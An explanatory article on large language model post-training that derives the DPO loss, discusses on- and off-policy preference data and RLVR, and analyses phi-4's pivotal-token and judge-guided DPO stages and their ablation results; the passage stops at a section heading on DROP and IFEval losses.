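# Combining multiple preference-optimisation stages in large language model post-training

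## What are supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation?

Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining produces a model that continues text rather than answering the user. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with news fragments and an entry on a plant-variety treaty. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

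Much of post-training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. Preference optimisation trains it on comparisons between a better and a worse answer, often with an algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers usually run SFT first. Many then run more than one preference stage, each with its own data, and some finish with reinforcement learning. Whether a later stage adds to the earlier ones or partly undoes them depends on how each stage changes the model's probabilities.

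### Tokens, log-probabilities and checkpoints

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.135 has a log-probability of about −2, and twenty such tokens make an answer with a log-probability of about −40. Values nearer zero mean more probable answers. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by 1, one answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

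Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at some point in training. DPO needs one because it compares the model with an earlier copy of itself.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

An SFT dataset consists of prompts, each with an answer to copy. If the answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss on that example is

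$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the answer tokens before position t. This is the pretraining loss on different data, with one usual change. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, developers mask the prompt, so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. For a sense of scale, No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) equates a loss of 2.3 per token with a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 with about 0.165. The datasets have grown quickly. By Lambert's figures, the SFT set for Tülu 3 in late 2024 held about 300 million tokens, and the reasoning set for Olmo 3, from the same institute a year later, about 20 billion.

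The SFT loss gives every answer token the same weight. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write each training method's update as a coefficient times the gradient of a token's log-probability, and for SFT the coefficient is always 1. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. It also rewards copying the poor demonstrations in the dataset along with the good ones.

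Their experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. The comparison-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and in the 6.7-billion-parameter models this difference in length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

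Nor does copying good answers push the bad ones away. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons, and tracked the log-probability of the answers that people had turned down. It rose too, and sometimes ended up higher than that of the preferred answers. The SFT loss contains no term for an answer outside the dataset, and two replies to the same question presumably share a good deal of vocabulary and tone, so training on one lifts both. (Hong and colleagues responded by putting a penalty for the worse answer into SFT itself, one of several attempts to merge the two stages.)

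### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. One of Lambert's example prompts asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer says something vague about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Both are fluent and on topic, but SFT on the chosen answer would teach the model nothing about the rejected one. The labels can come from a person, another language model, or a program that checks whether the answer is right.

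To train on such verdicts, researchers assume that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often a judge prefers one answer to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same reward. The chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property. Lambert treats the model as a useful approximation. It cannot represent cyclic preferences, for instance, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

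A model can learn from a preference pair only what differs between the two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the stances that models take on contested topics at many points during post-training. SFT on real chat logs raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. When they then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 13 points. They argue that this is because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. Preference training did move the stances when they built pairs whose answers expressed different values.

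### Deriving DPO

The older route from pairs to a better model has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts r, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it saw in training, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

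Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the stage began. The KL divergence is the average of log π − log π_ref over answers that the new model generates, so it measures how far the model has moved from the reference. Beta (β) sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by β and rearranging turns it into a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal. That distribution is

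$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β makes differences in reward matter more. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

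Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. It drops out once the formula is solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the Z term is the same for both, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. What remains is the probability of the recorded preference in terms of two language models. Its negative logarithm, with the trainable model π in place of π*, is the DPO loss:

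$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\log \pi(y_c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)) - (\log \pi(y_r) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r))\big]\Big)$$

The subscripts c and r stand for chosen and rejected, and each probability is conditional on the prompt. The quantity inside σ, called the reward margin, is beta times how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the two answers.

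The match with the reinforcement learning objective is exact only in theory, because it requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, pairs that cover the possible answers well, and training that reaches the optimum. In practice, training makes a few passes over a finite set of pairs, so the learning rate and the number of passes also affect how far the model moves from its starting point.

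### A worked example

Take β = 0.1 and one pair.

| Answer | Log-probability under the reference | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −39 | −4 |

When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693. Afterwards, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−4)) = 0.6, and the loss is −log σ(0.6), about 0.44. The rejected answer began about 150 times as probable as the chosen one and ended less probable. The loss depends only on the change of 6 in the gap between their log-probabilities, regardless of which answer is more probable.

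With β = 0.5, the same movement would give a margin of 3 and a loss of about 0.05, so moving further would barely reduce the loss. This is why a high β keeps the model near its reference. Updates also shrink as the margin grows, because the DPO gradient contains the factor σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of the earlier example and 0.35 at the end. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

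The loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the chosen answer. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen from −40 to −42 and the rejected one's from −35 to −43, the gap would again have changed by 6 and the loss would again be 0.44. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) describes both likelihoods dropping steadily while the gap grew, even when the chosen answers were of high quality. The lost probability has to go to other answers, perhaps ones that appear nowhere in the data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the practical effect of this shift is not well known, and offers it as one possible reason why training on fresh answers can beat plain DPO.

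### Stages, rounds and where the answers come from

A stage is one training run with its own data or objective, starting from the previous run's model. SFT followed by DPO makes two stages. A round, which papers often call an iteration, is a repetition of the same kind of stage on freshly generated data. Two rounds of DPO means running DPO, generating new answers with the resulting model, labelling them and running DPO again.

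A new preference stage normally starts from two copies of the previous stage's final checkpoint, training one and keeping the other frozen as the reference. The margin therefore resets to zero and the loss to 0.693, whatever the model learned before. Beta now limits movement away from the previous stage's model, and the loss no longer refers to the original SFT model. In the idealised mathematics, the two stages' rewards add together, each divided by its own beta.

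On-policy data are answers written by the model being trained, and off-policy data are answers written by other or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" covers only data from the model's current version. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* notes that in preference tuning, people also use the term for answers from the checkpoint at the start of the stage.

Whether on-policy or off-policy pairs work better seems to depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, gave three models a round of DPO with each kind, using the same small preference model to label all the pairs. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges chat answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved more with on-policy pairs (24.6% to 34.0%) than with off-policy ones (27.7%). Zephyr-7B, which had been through SFT only, improved more with off-policy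 pairs (8.1% to 20.8%) than with on-policy ones (13.7%). After that off-policy round, on-policy pairs worked better for Zephyr's next round. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs diverse answers early on and high-quality ones later. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, gained almost nothing from off-policy pairs (5.8% to 6.0%) and got worse with on-policy ones (4.2%), which they interpret as a sign that it was still in the early phase.

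Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO generates pairs from the current model during training. This distinction is separate from the one between on-policy and off-policy data. If a developer samples answers from the SFT checkpoint, labels them and then trains on that fixed set, the data are on-policy in the loose sense, but the training is offline. By the end of the run, the model may differ substantially from the checkpoint that generated the answers.

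Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much this drift matters by varying how often the generating copy was updated to match the training copy. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.4% on the Math500 set of mathematics problems. Offline DPO raised the score to 53.7%, while updating the generating copy every 100 steps raised it to 58.9% and updating it every step raised it to 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with updates every ten steps, and 83.1% with updates every step. Occasional updates gave nearly all of the benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who would rather run a few rounds than a fully online system.

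Freshness may be only part of the explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of repeated rounds to the explicit preference model that labels the new answers, and reports an offline method that distils such a model and performs about as well as iterative DPO. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a reward model to rank the chat pairs for their offline runs, and those runs still trailed by a wide margin. Freshness and the explicit preference model probably both contribute.

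### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is right by comparing a final number with the reference solution or by running code against tests. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores each 1 or 0, and training makes the successful ones more probable. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Tülu 3 introduced the term RLVR in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 popularised the method soon after.

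RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, which excludes tone, helpfulness and most open-ended writing. It overlaps with preference optimisation, though. Lanchantin and colleagues made DPO pairs for mathematics from verified correct answers and incorrect ones, and online DPO scored about as well as GRPO. Some developers use both methods in turn. Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, went through a form of DPO and then a final RLVR stage. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert says he thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, since most large laboratories have the resources for methods that can achieve better results.

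### What the benchmarks measure

Seven types of benchmark serve to compare the stages.

- Knowledge: multiple-choice exam questions across academic subjects, as in MMLU, scored by the share answered correctly.
- Mathematics: problems with a definite final answer, as in MATH and its subset Math500, which a program or a model compares with the reference.
- Code: short programming tasks, as in HumanEval, where the model's program has to pass a set of tests.
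- Instruction following: requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit or a required format, as in IFEval.
- Judged chat: open-ended requests, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a strong language model compares the answer with another model's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so some scores correct for length.
- Short factual questions: questions with one brief answer, as in SimpleQA, where the model answers from memory and the grader counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
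- Safety: harmful requests that the model should decline, often alongside harmless ones that resemble them, to catch over-refusal (declining requests that are harmless).

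## How did phi-4 build its two preference stages?

Microsoft released phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, in December 2024. Its researchers set out the training in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The recipe has two DPO stages that teach quite different things. In the first, each answer in a pair is a single token, and the labels come from checking where that token tends to lead. The second uses pairs of whole answers, which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored. (Microsoft calls these two rounds, but each has its own kind of data, so they are stages in the sense used here.)

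Phi-4 first went through SFT on about 8 billion tokens covering mathematics, code, reasoning, conversation, safety and the model's identity, with data in 40 languages. The first DPO stage was much smaller, with about 250,000 pairs. Nearly all of them had one token on each side, so the loss covered only about half a million answer tokens.

### Finding the tokens that decide an answer

A model may solve a problem in some attempts and not in others. If it finishes an answer many times from the same prefix, meaning the question plus the answer so far, the share of correct results estimates its chance of success from that point. Repeating this after every token shows how each token changes that chance. Microsoft's researchers found that a few tokens often account for much of the change, and they call these pivotal tokens.

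The Phi-4 Technical Report illustrates this with GPT-4o and a problem about two cubic equations. The first, x³ + 3x² + 4x − 11 = 0, has roots a, b and c. The second, x³ + rx² + sx + t = 0, has roots a+b, b+c and c+a, and the task is to find t. GPT-4o's chance of success at the start was 0.31. In one answer, the model wrote that t is the "negative" of the product of the roots, and that token raised the chance from 0.42 to 0.93. Shortly afterwards, the token "(a", which began the expression (a+b)(b+c)(c+a), lowered the chance from 0.95 to 0.71. The answer still reached the correct result, 23. Each estimate used 529 completions, giving a standard error of about 0.02, so neither change is due to sampling error.

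The chance before a token is the average of the chances after every possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. If a token has probability q, it therefore changes the chance by

$$(1-q)\,(s - o)$$

where s is the chance of success after that token and o is the average chance after the alternatives. GPT-4o gave "negative" a probability of 0.31, so the alternatives must have succeeded only about 19% of the time. The likeliest of them was "product", at 0.66, which leaves out the minus sign. The token "(a" had a probability of 0.12, and the alternatives to it succeeded about 98% of the time. Yet writing out the product is perfectly correct mathematics. GPT-4o was just less likely to finish the problem from there.

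Testing every prefix of every answer would be very expensive. Pivotal token search (PTS) avoids most of the work by dividing the answer repeatedly:

1. Estimate the chance of success before and after a segment, starting with the whole answer.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, stop searching that segment.
3. Otherwise split the segment in two and treat each part the same way.
4. If a segment is a single token and still changes the chance by at least the threshold, keep it, along with the text before it.

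For example, the chance of success for an eight-token answer might start at 0.40, reach 0.42 after four tokens, 0.93 after the fifth and 0.95 after the sixth, and end at 1. The threshold here is 0.2, the size of change that Microsoft marks in its illustration. If the search splits the answer evenly, it drops the first four tokens together, because they change the chance by only 0.02. It then splits the other four, drops the last two, and splits the remaining pair to isolate the fifth. This takes five estimates instead of nine, and the difference grows with the length of the answer.

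The actual algorithm splits a segment where the running total of log-probability reaches its midpoint, so a long run of predictable words can end up on one side. This probably saves further work because, by the formula above, a token with probability q can change the chance of success by at most 1 − q, which is 0.1 for a token with 90% probability.

The search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.4 and another in the same segment lowers it by 0.4, the segment shows no net change and the search discards it. Microsoft's researchers write that the search finds every pivotal token when the chance moves almost entirely in one direction through the answer. They also write that it finds only pivotal tokens, but this depends on accurate estimates. With 20 completions per estimate, two prefixes that both have a true chance of 0.5 would appear to differ by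 0.2 or more about a quarter of the time. With 100 completions, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Microsoft ran the search only on questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions. If a model solves a question 97% of the time, a successful answer raises its probability of success by only 3 percentage points overall. Similarly, RLVR gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt receives the same score.

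### Turning pivotal tokens into pairs

Each pair's prompt is the question plus the answer up to the pivotal token. The chosen response is one token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is one token that lowers it. Microsoft's researchers took both tokens from the completions they had already sampled to estimate the chance of success at that prefix.

In the GPT-4o example, a natural pair would prefer "negative" to "product". If training raised the probability of "negative" from 0.31 to 0.66, and the alternatives kept their relative shares of the remaining probability, the chance of success at that point would rise from 0.42 to about 0.68.

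In one published pair, the problem is an equation with a fraction on each side. The chosen token begins "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one begins "multiplying both sides by". Both methods are valid, but the model was more reliable with the first. Microsoft's researchers say that pivotal tokens are often choices between valid methods rather than mistakes, and they believe that training on them steers phi-4 towards the methods it handles best. In a Python example, the rejected token looks more like an error. Each number in a sequence must be either double the previous one or a third of it. After a test for doubling, the chosen token starts a test for divisibility by three, while the rejected one starts another doubling.

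The labels depend on what a particular model can finish, so pairs from one model may suit another badly. For example, a stronger model might do equally well with either way of clearing the fractions.

Single-token pairs also ease a problem with ordinary DPO, whose loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. A network gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. On a single-token pair, the DPO gradient pushes the chosen token's score up and the rejected token's score down by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. That change always makes the chosen token more probable, but in practice the examples share the same parameters, so an update for one can disturb another.

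### The argument against whole-answer pairs

The Phi-4 Technical Report argues that DPO would have learned poorly from the full GPT-4o answer as the chosen response. DPO would raise the log-probability of every token in it, including "(a". The push on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the token's probability, so "(a" would get a stronger push (0.88) than "negative" (0.69), even though "(a" made failure more likely. The answer also contains many tokens with probabilities far below 0.31 that barely affect the result, and their gradients would add noise. The report adds that once two answers diverge, each token follows a different text, so comparing their log-probabilities provides little useful signal. That signal should come from the first tokens after the split.

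This argument is right about a single pair, but the problem matters less over a large dataset. If "(a" lowers the chance of success, it will appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so with enough pairs, training should push against it more than for it. The argument is therefore mainly about efficiency. Phi-4's experiments don't show how large the efficiency gain is, because its two stages differ in their questions and source of labels as well as in the length of the answers. A fair test would build both kinds of pair from the same checked answers.

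### Judged whole answers

PTS needs a way to check the result, such as a known answer or tests for code, so it cannot be used on requests for advice or for a friendly email. The second stage covers such requests with judge-guided DPO, in which another language model scores whole answers.

The prompts came from public instruction-tuning datasets, with others about safety. For each prompt, Microsoft's researchers collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4t (an earlier OpenAI model) and phi-4, and paired them in various combinations. GPT-4o also judged the answers. The researchers told it to list each answer's faults and the cause of each, such as a factual or logical error, then discuss the main differences, and only then score each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, style and detail. They also told it not to penalise an answer for its length unless the user had asked for a particular level of detail.

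In some pairs, the chosen answer was the one with the higher accuracy score. In others, it was the one with the higher average score for accuracy, style and detail. These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one answer scores 5 for accuracy and 3 for both style and detail, while another scores 4, 5 and 5. The first would be chosen for its accuracy, but the second has the higher average, at 4.7 compared with 3.7. Two-thirds of the judged pairs used accuracy alone, which presumably limited how much phi-4 learned to favour style and detail over accuracy.

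These labels are weaker evidence than those in the first stage because GPT-4o assigned the accuracy scores, often to its own answers. In discussing benchmarks, Microsoft's researchers warn that language-model judges sometimes favour style and fluency over sound reasoning. On the other hand, pairs that rank a GPT-4o answer above one of phi-4's can teach phi-4 skills that its own samples lack, much as in delta learning, where a model learns from the difference between a stronger and a weaker model's answers.

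### The two data mixtures

| Stage | Data | Pairs | Share of stage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pivotal-token DPO | Multiple-choice questions | 132,859 | 53.1% |
| | Mathematics | 76,552 | 30.6% |
| | Python | 16,080 | 6.4% |
| | C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust | 21,806 | 8.7% |
| | "Unknown + safety" | 3,000 | 1.2% |
| | **Total** | **250,297** | |
| Judge-guided DPO | Judged on accuracy | 532,000 | 63.2% |
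| | Judged on the average score | 266,000 | 31.6% |
| | "Unknown + safety" | 43,842 | 5.2% |
| | **Total** | **841,842** | |

Phi-4 learns from the "unknown" data to say when it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing. The "unknown" and safety pairs together make up a small share of each stage, but the second stage has nearly 15 times as many of them as the first.

Over half of the first stage's data consists of multiple-choice questions, which suit the method less well than mathematics does. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which falls within the 20–80% window. On such a question, the pivotal token could be just the letter of the correct option, and the pair would then teach a fact rather than a better way to reason. It is unclear how many pairs are like this. In Microsoft's tests, the first stage helped most on reasoning-heavy benchmarks, and the second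 helped most on ArenaHard, which a GPT-4 model judges.

### Pivotal tokens after phi-4

Microsoft seems to have moved away from PTS in its next Phi models. Phi-4-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, followed in February 2025. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training data for function calling, summarisation, instruction following and code completion, but does not mention pivotal tokens in that description. Microsoft also trained an experimental reasoning version using DPO on 300,000 pairs of whole answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

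In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed that approach into a full recipe. They had DeepSeek-R1 generate roughly eight solutions to each mathematics question that lacked one. They trained the model to imitate the correct solutions in two stages, then used the incorrect ones, which are normally discarded, as the rejected answers in a DPO stage with sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. The DPO stage raised the score on Math500 from 89.3% to 93.6%, and on the AIME 2024 competition from 43.3% to 50.0%. A final RLVR stage raised the scores to 94.6% and 57.5%.

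The Math500 gain suggests that training on whole-answer pairs can improve reasoning despite the noise that worried phi-4's developers. The AIME gain is less certain, because the competition has only 30 questions. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's average AIME score over five runs could change by 5 to 10 points when the five runs were repeated.

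Abdin and colleagues built Phi-4-reasoning without a new preference stage. They fine-tuned phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts, with answers and long reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, and made a second version with a short run of GRPO. They also tried starting from the checkpoint before phi-4's post-training. The two starting points gave similar results on reasoning benchmarks, but starting from phi-4 was slightly better for safety. So phi-4's earlier SFT and DPO gave no clear advantage in reasoning after this much further training. The comparison covers all of phi-4's post-training and cannot isolate the effect of PTS.

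PTS may also work poorly on long reasoning traces. Each completion takes more compute, and a model that checks its work can recover from a bad choice. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much single tokens matter in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They chose 500 mathematics problems that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts, and stopped one solution to each at a point where the model was unusually unsure of the next token. They then tried every next token with a probability of at least 1%, sampling 128 continuations from each. The success rates for the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by 14.1 points at the 90th percentile.

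Gaps of 20 points therefore look rare in this model, even where its next token is uncertain. The true gaps are probably smaller than the measured ones, because the best and worst of about five noisy estimates would differ by several points even if all the tokens were equally good. But the differences are not just noise, since Yang and colleagues could partly predict them from the model's internal activations, and choosing tokens with those predictions improved its accuracy. PTS also searches whole answers for rare large jumps, whereas this experiment sampled one position per problem.

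Other researchers have looked for ways to concentrate preference training on the tokens that matter that need less computation. *TD-DPO* (2026) lists ten token-level methods, some of which weight tokens differently while others train on only a few. One of them, *ConfPO* (2025), keeps only the tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability. This needs no extra sampling, and it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Low probability is only a rough guide to importance, however. The model cannot have been almost certain to write a pivotal token, but most improbable tokens are not pivotal, as the GPT-4o example shows. Such a filter could also keep "(a" in a chosen answer, and training would still push its probability in the wrong direction. Step-DPO, one of the methods in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), takes a middle course by comparing whole reasoning steps.

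The idea has also spread beyond preference training. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) identifies "critical tokens" in reinforcement learning on numbers longer than those in the model's earlier training. The model was unusually uncertain about these tokens, and whenever it got one wrong, the final answer was wrong too. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses the term "pivotal" for tokens that lead to especially likely or unlikely continuations. Its sampling rule favours the tokens that lead to likely continuations and requires no training. This definition of "pivotal" depends on the probability the model assigns to the rest of the answer, not on whether the answer is right.

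The GitHub user codelion created a repository for an open implementation of PTS in May 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Pivotal Token Search* (2025). The software finds pivotal tokens and turns them into DPO datasets. It can also produce steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. But no independent replication of phi-4's first stage seems to have appeared, so the evidence that PTS improved the model still comes from Microsoft's own comparison of the stages.

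## How much did each phi-4 stage add, alone and together?

Microsoft's researchers ran an ablation, leaving out some of phi-4's post-training stages to see what each one contributed. They compared four versions: one with SFT only, one with SFT and the pivotal-token stage, one with SFT and the judge-guided stage, and the released model, which had all three.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the SFT model scored 47.3%. The pivotal-token stage alone raised the score by 6.3 points, and the judge-guided stage alone raised it by 5.1. If these gains had simply added up, the released model would have gained 11.4 points. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, it gained 8.8. The difference of −2.6 is the interaction, which is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. With $s_0$ for the SFT score, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the scores with one preference stage, and $s_{12}$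 for the score with both,

$$\text{interaction} = (s_{12}-s_0)-\big[(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_0)\big] = s_{12}-s_1-s_2+s_0$$

An interaction of zero means each stage changes a score by the same amount with or without the other. If both stages raise the score, a negative interaction means their gains overlap, and if both lower it, a positive interaction means their losses overlap.

| Benchmark | SFT | Pivotal-token only | Judge-guided only | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Interaction |
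|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 11.4 | 8.8 | −2.6 |
| MMLU | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 13.4 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | −0.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 7.5 | 4.9 | −2.6 |
| PhiBench | 48.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 11.1 | 8.0 | −3.1 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 22.9 | 18.7 | −4.2 |
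| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 | −7.7 | −7.3 | +0.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | −6.4 | −3.2 | +3.2 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, HumanEval+ runs more tests on each program than HumanEval does, and PhiBench is Microsoft's internal benchmark. DROP asks questions about a passage, and many of them require counting or arithmetic.

The ablation covered three more benchmarks. HumanEval scores followed a similar pattern to HumanEval+, rising from 79.5 to 82.6 with both stages. Scores on MGSM, which tests grade-school mathematics in several languages, stayed between 80.6 and 81.5. SimpleQA scores fell from 3.7 to about 3, largely because phi-4 learned to decline questions it couldn't answer.

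Current models have far surpassed these scores. Abdin and colleagues already listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84% on GPQA in April 2025.

### Are the stages complementary?

Microsoft's researchers call the two stages complementary. If this means the released model beat all three other versions, it is true on six of the twelve benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval, HumanEval+, PhiBench and ArenaHard. The released model's margin over the better single-stage version was 5.6 points on ArenaHard, 2.5 on GPQA and 1.7 on PhiBench, but at most 1 point on the other three.

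On MMLU and MATH, the pivotal-token stage alone did as well as both stages together. On DROP, it did much better alone.

On every benchmark where both stages helped, their combined gain was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, so the claim that they are "complementary" fails if it means that the gains add up. The judge-guided stage raised MMLU-Pro by 5.3 points on its own, but by only 0.4 after the pivotal-token stage. Its gain likewise fell from 5.1 to 2.5 points on GPQA and from 13.1 to 8.9 on ArenaHard.

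The Phi-4 Technical Report also says that pivotal-token DPO is most useful on reasoning-heavy tasks, naming GPQA and MATH. This is clearly right for MATH, but on GPQA pivotal-token DPO beat the judge-guided stage by only 1.2 points. Its largest gain was on ArenaHard, at 9.8 points.

The unweighted average over the twelve benchmarks is 63.7 for SFT alone, 67.2 with the pivotal-token stage added, 65.5 with the judge-guided stage added, and 67.6 with both. By this crude measure, the pivotal-token stage alone produced about 90% of the joint gain, or about 70% if DROP is excluded. The value of the judge-guided stage therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives to ArenaHard and to the loss on DROP.

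Part of the overlap could come from the percentage scale, since points are harder to gain as a score rises. One way to check this for ArenaHard is to add the two stages' gains in log-odds of winning, which correspond to differences in reward in the Bradley–Terry model. This predicts a score of about 77.8 for the released model. It actually scored 75.4, so more than half of the 4.2-point shortfall found by adding percentage points remains. For GPQA, the choice of scale makes almost no difference because scores are close to 50%.

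The stages may also have taught some of the same things, possibly including how to give the final answer in the expected form. When Microsoft's researchers tested models on recent mathematics competitions, every model, including phi-4, often failed to put its final answer in the requested box. If the SFT model lost marks on other benchmarks in a similar way, either preference stage might have fixed the problem, leaving less for the other to fix. The published scores don't show whether gains came from better formatting or better reasoning.

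### Why did judged answers add so little on MATH?

The judge-guided stage raised the MATH score by 0.5 points on its own but lowered it by 0.1 points when it followed the pivotal-token stage. This may be partly because GPT-4o, which judged mathematical accuracy in that stage, solved fewer of these problems than the model it was judging. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives GPT-4o 74.6% on MATH, while phi-4 reached 77.1% with SFT alone. GPT-4o could still have been a useful judge, since checking an answer can be easier than finding one, but the pivotal-token stage had known answers to check against.

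GPQA fits this explanation reasonably well. GPT-4o scored 50.6%, above the SFT model's 47.3%, and the judge-guided stage added 5.1 points. But that gain took phi-4 past GPT-4o, so the stage did more than pass on the judge's ability to answer.

### The losses on DROP and IFEval

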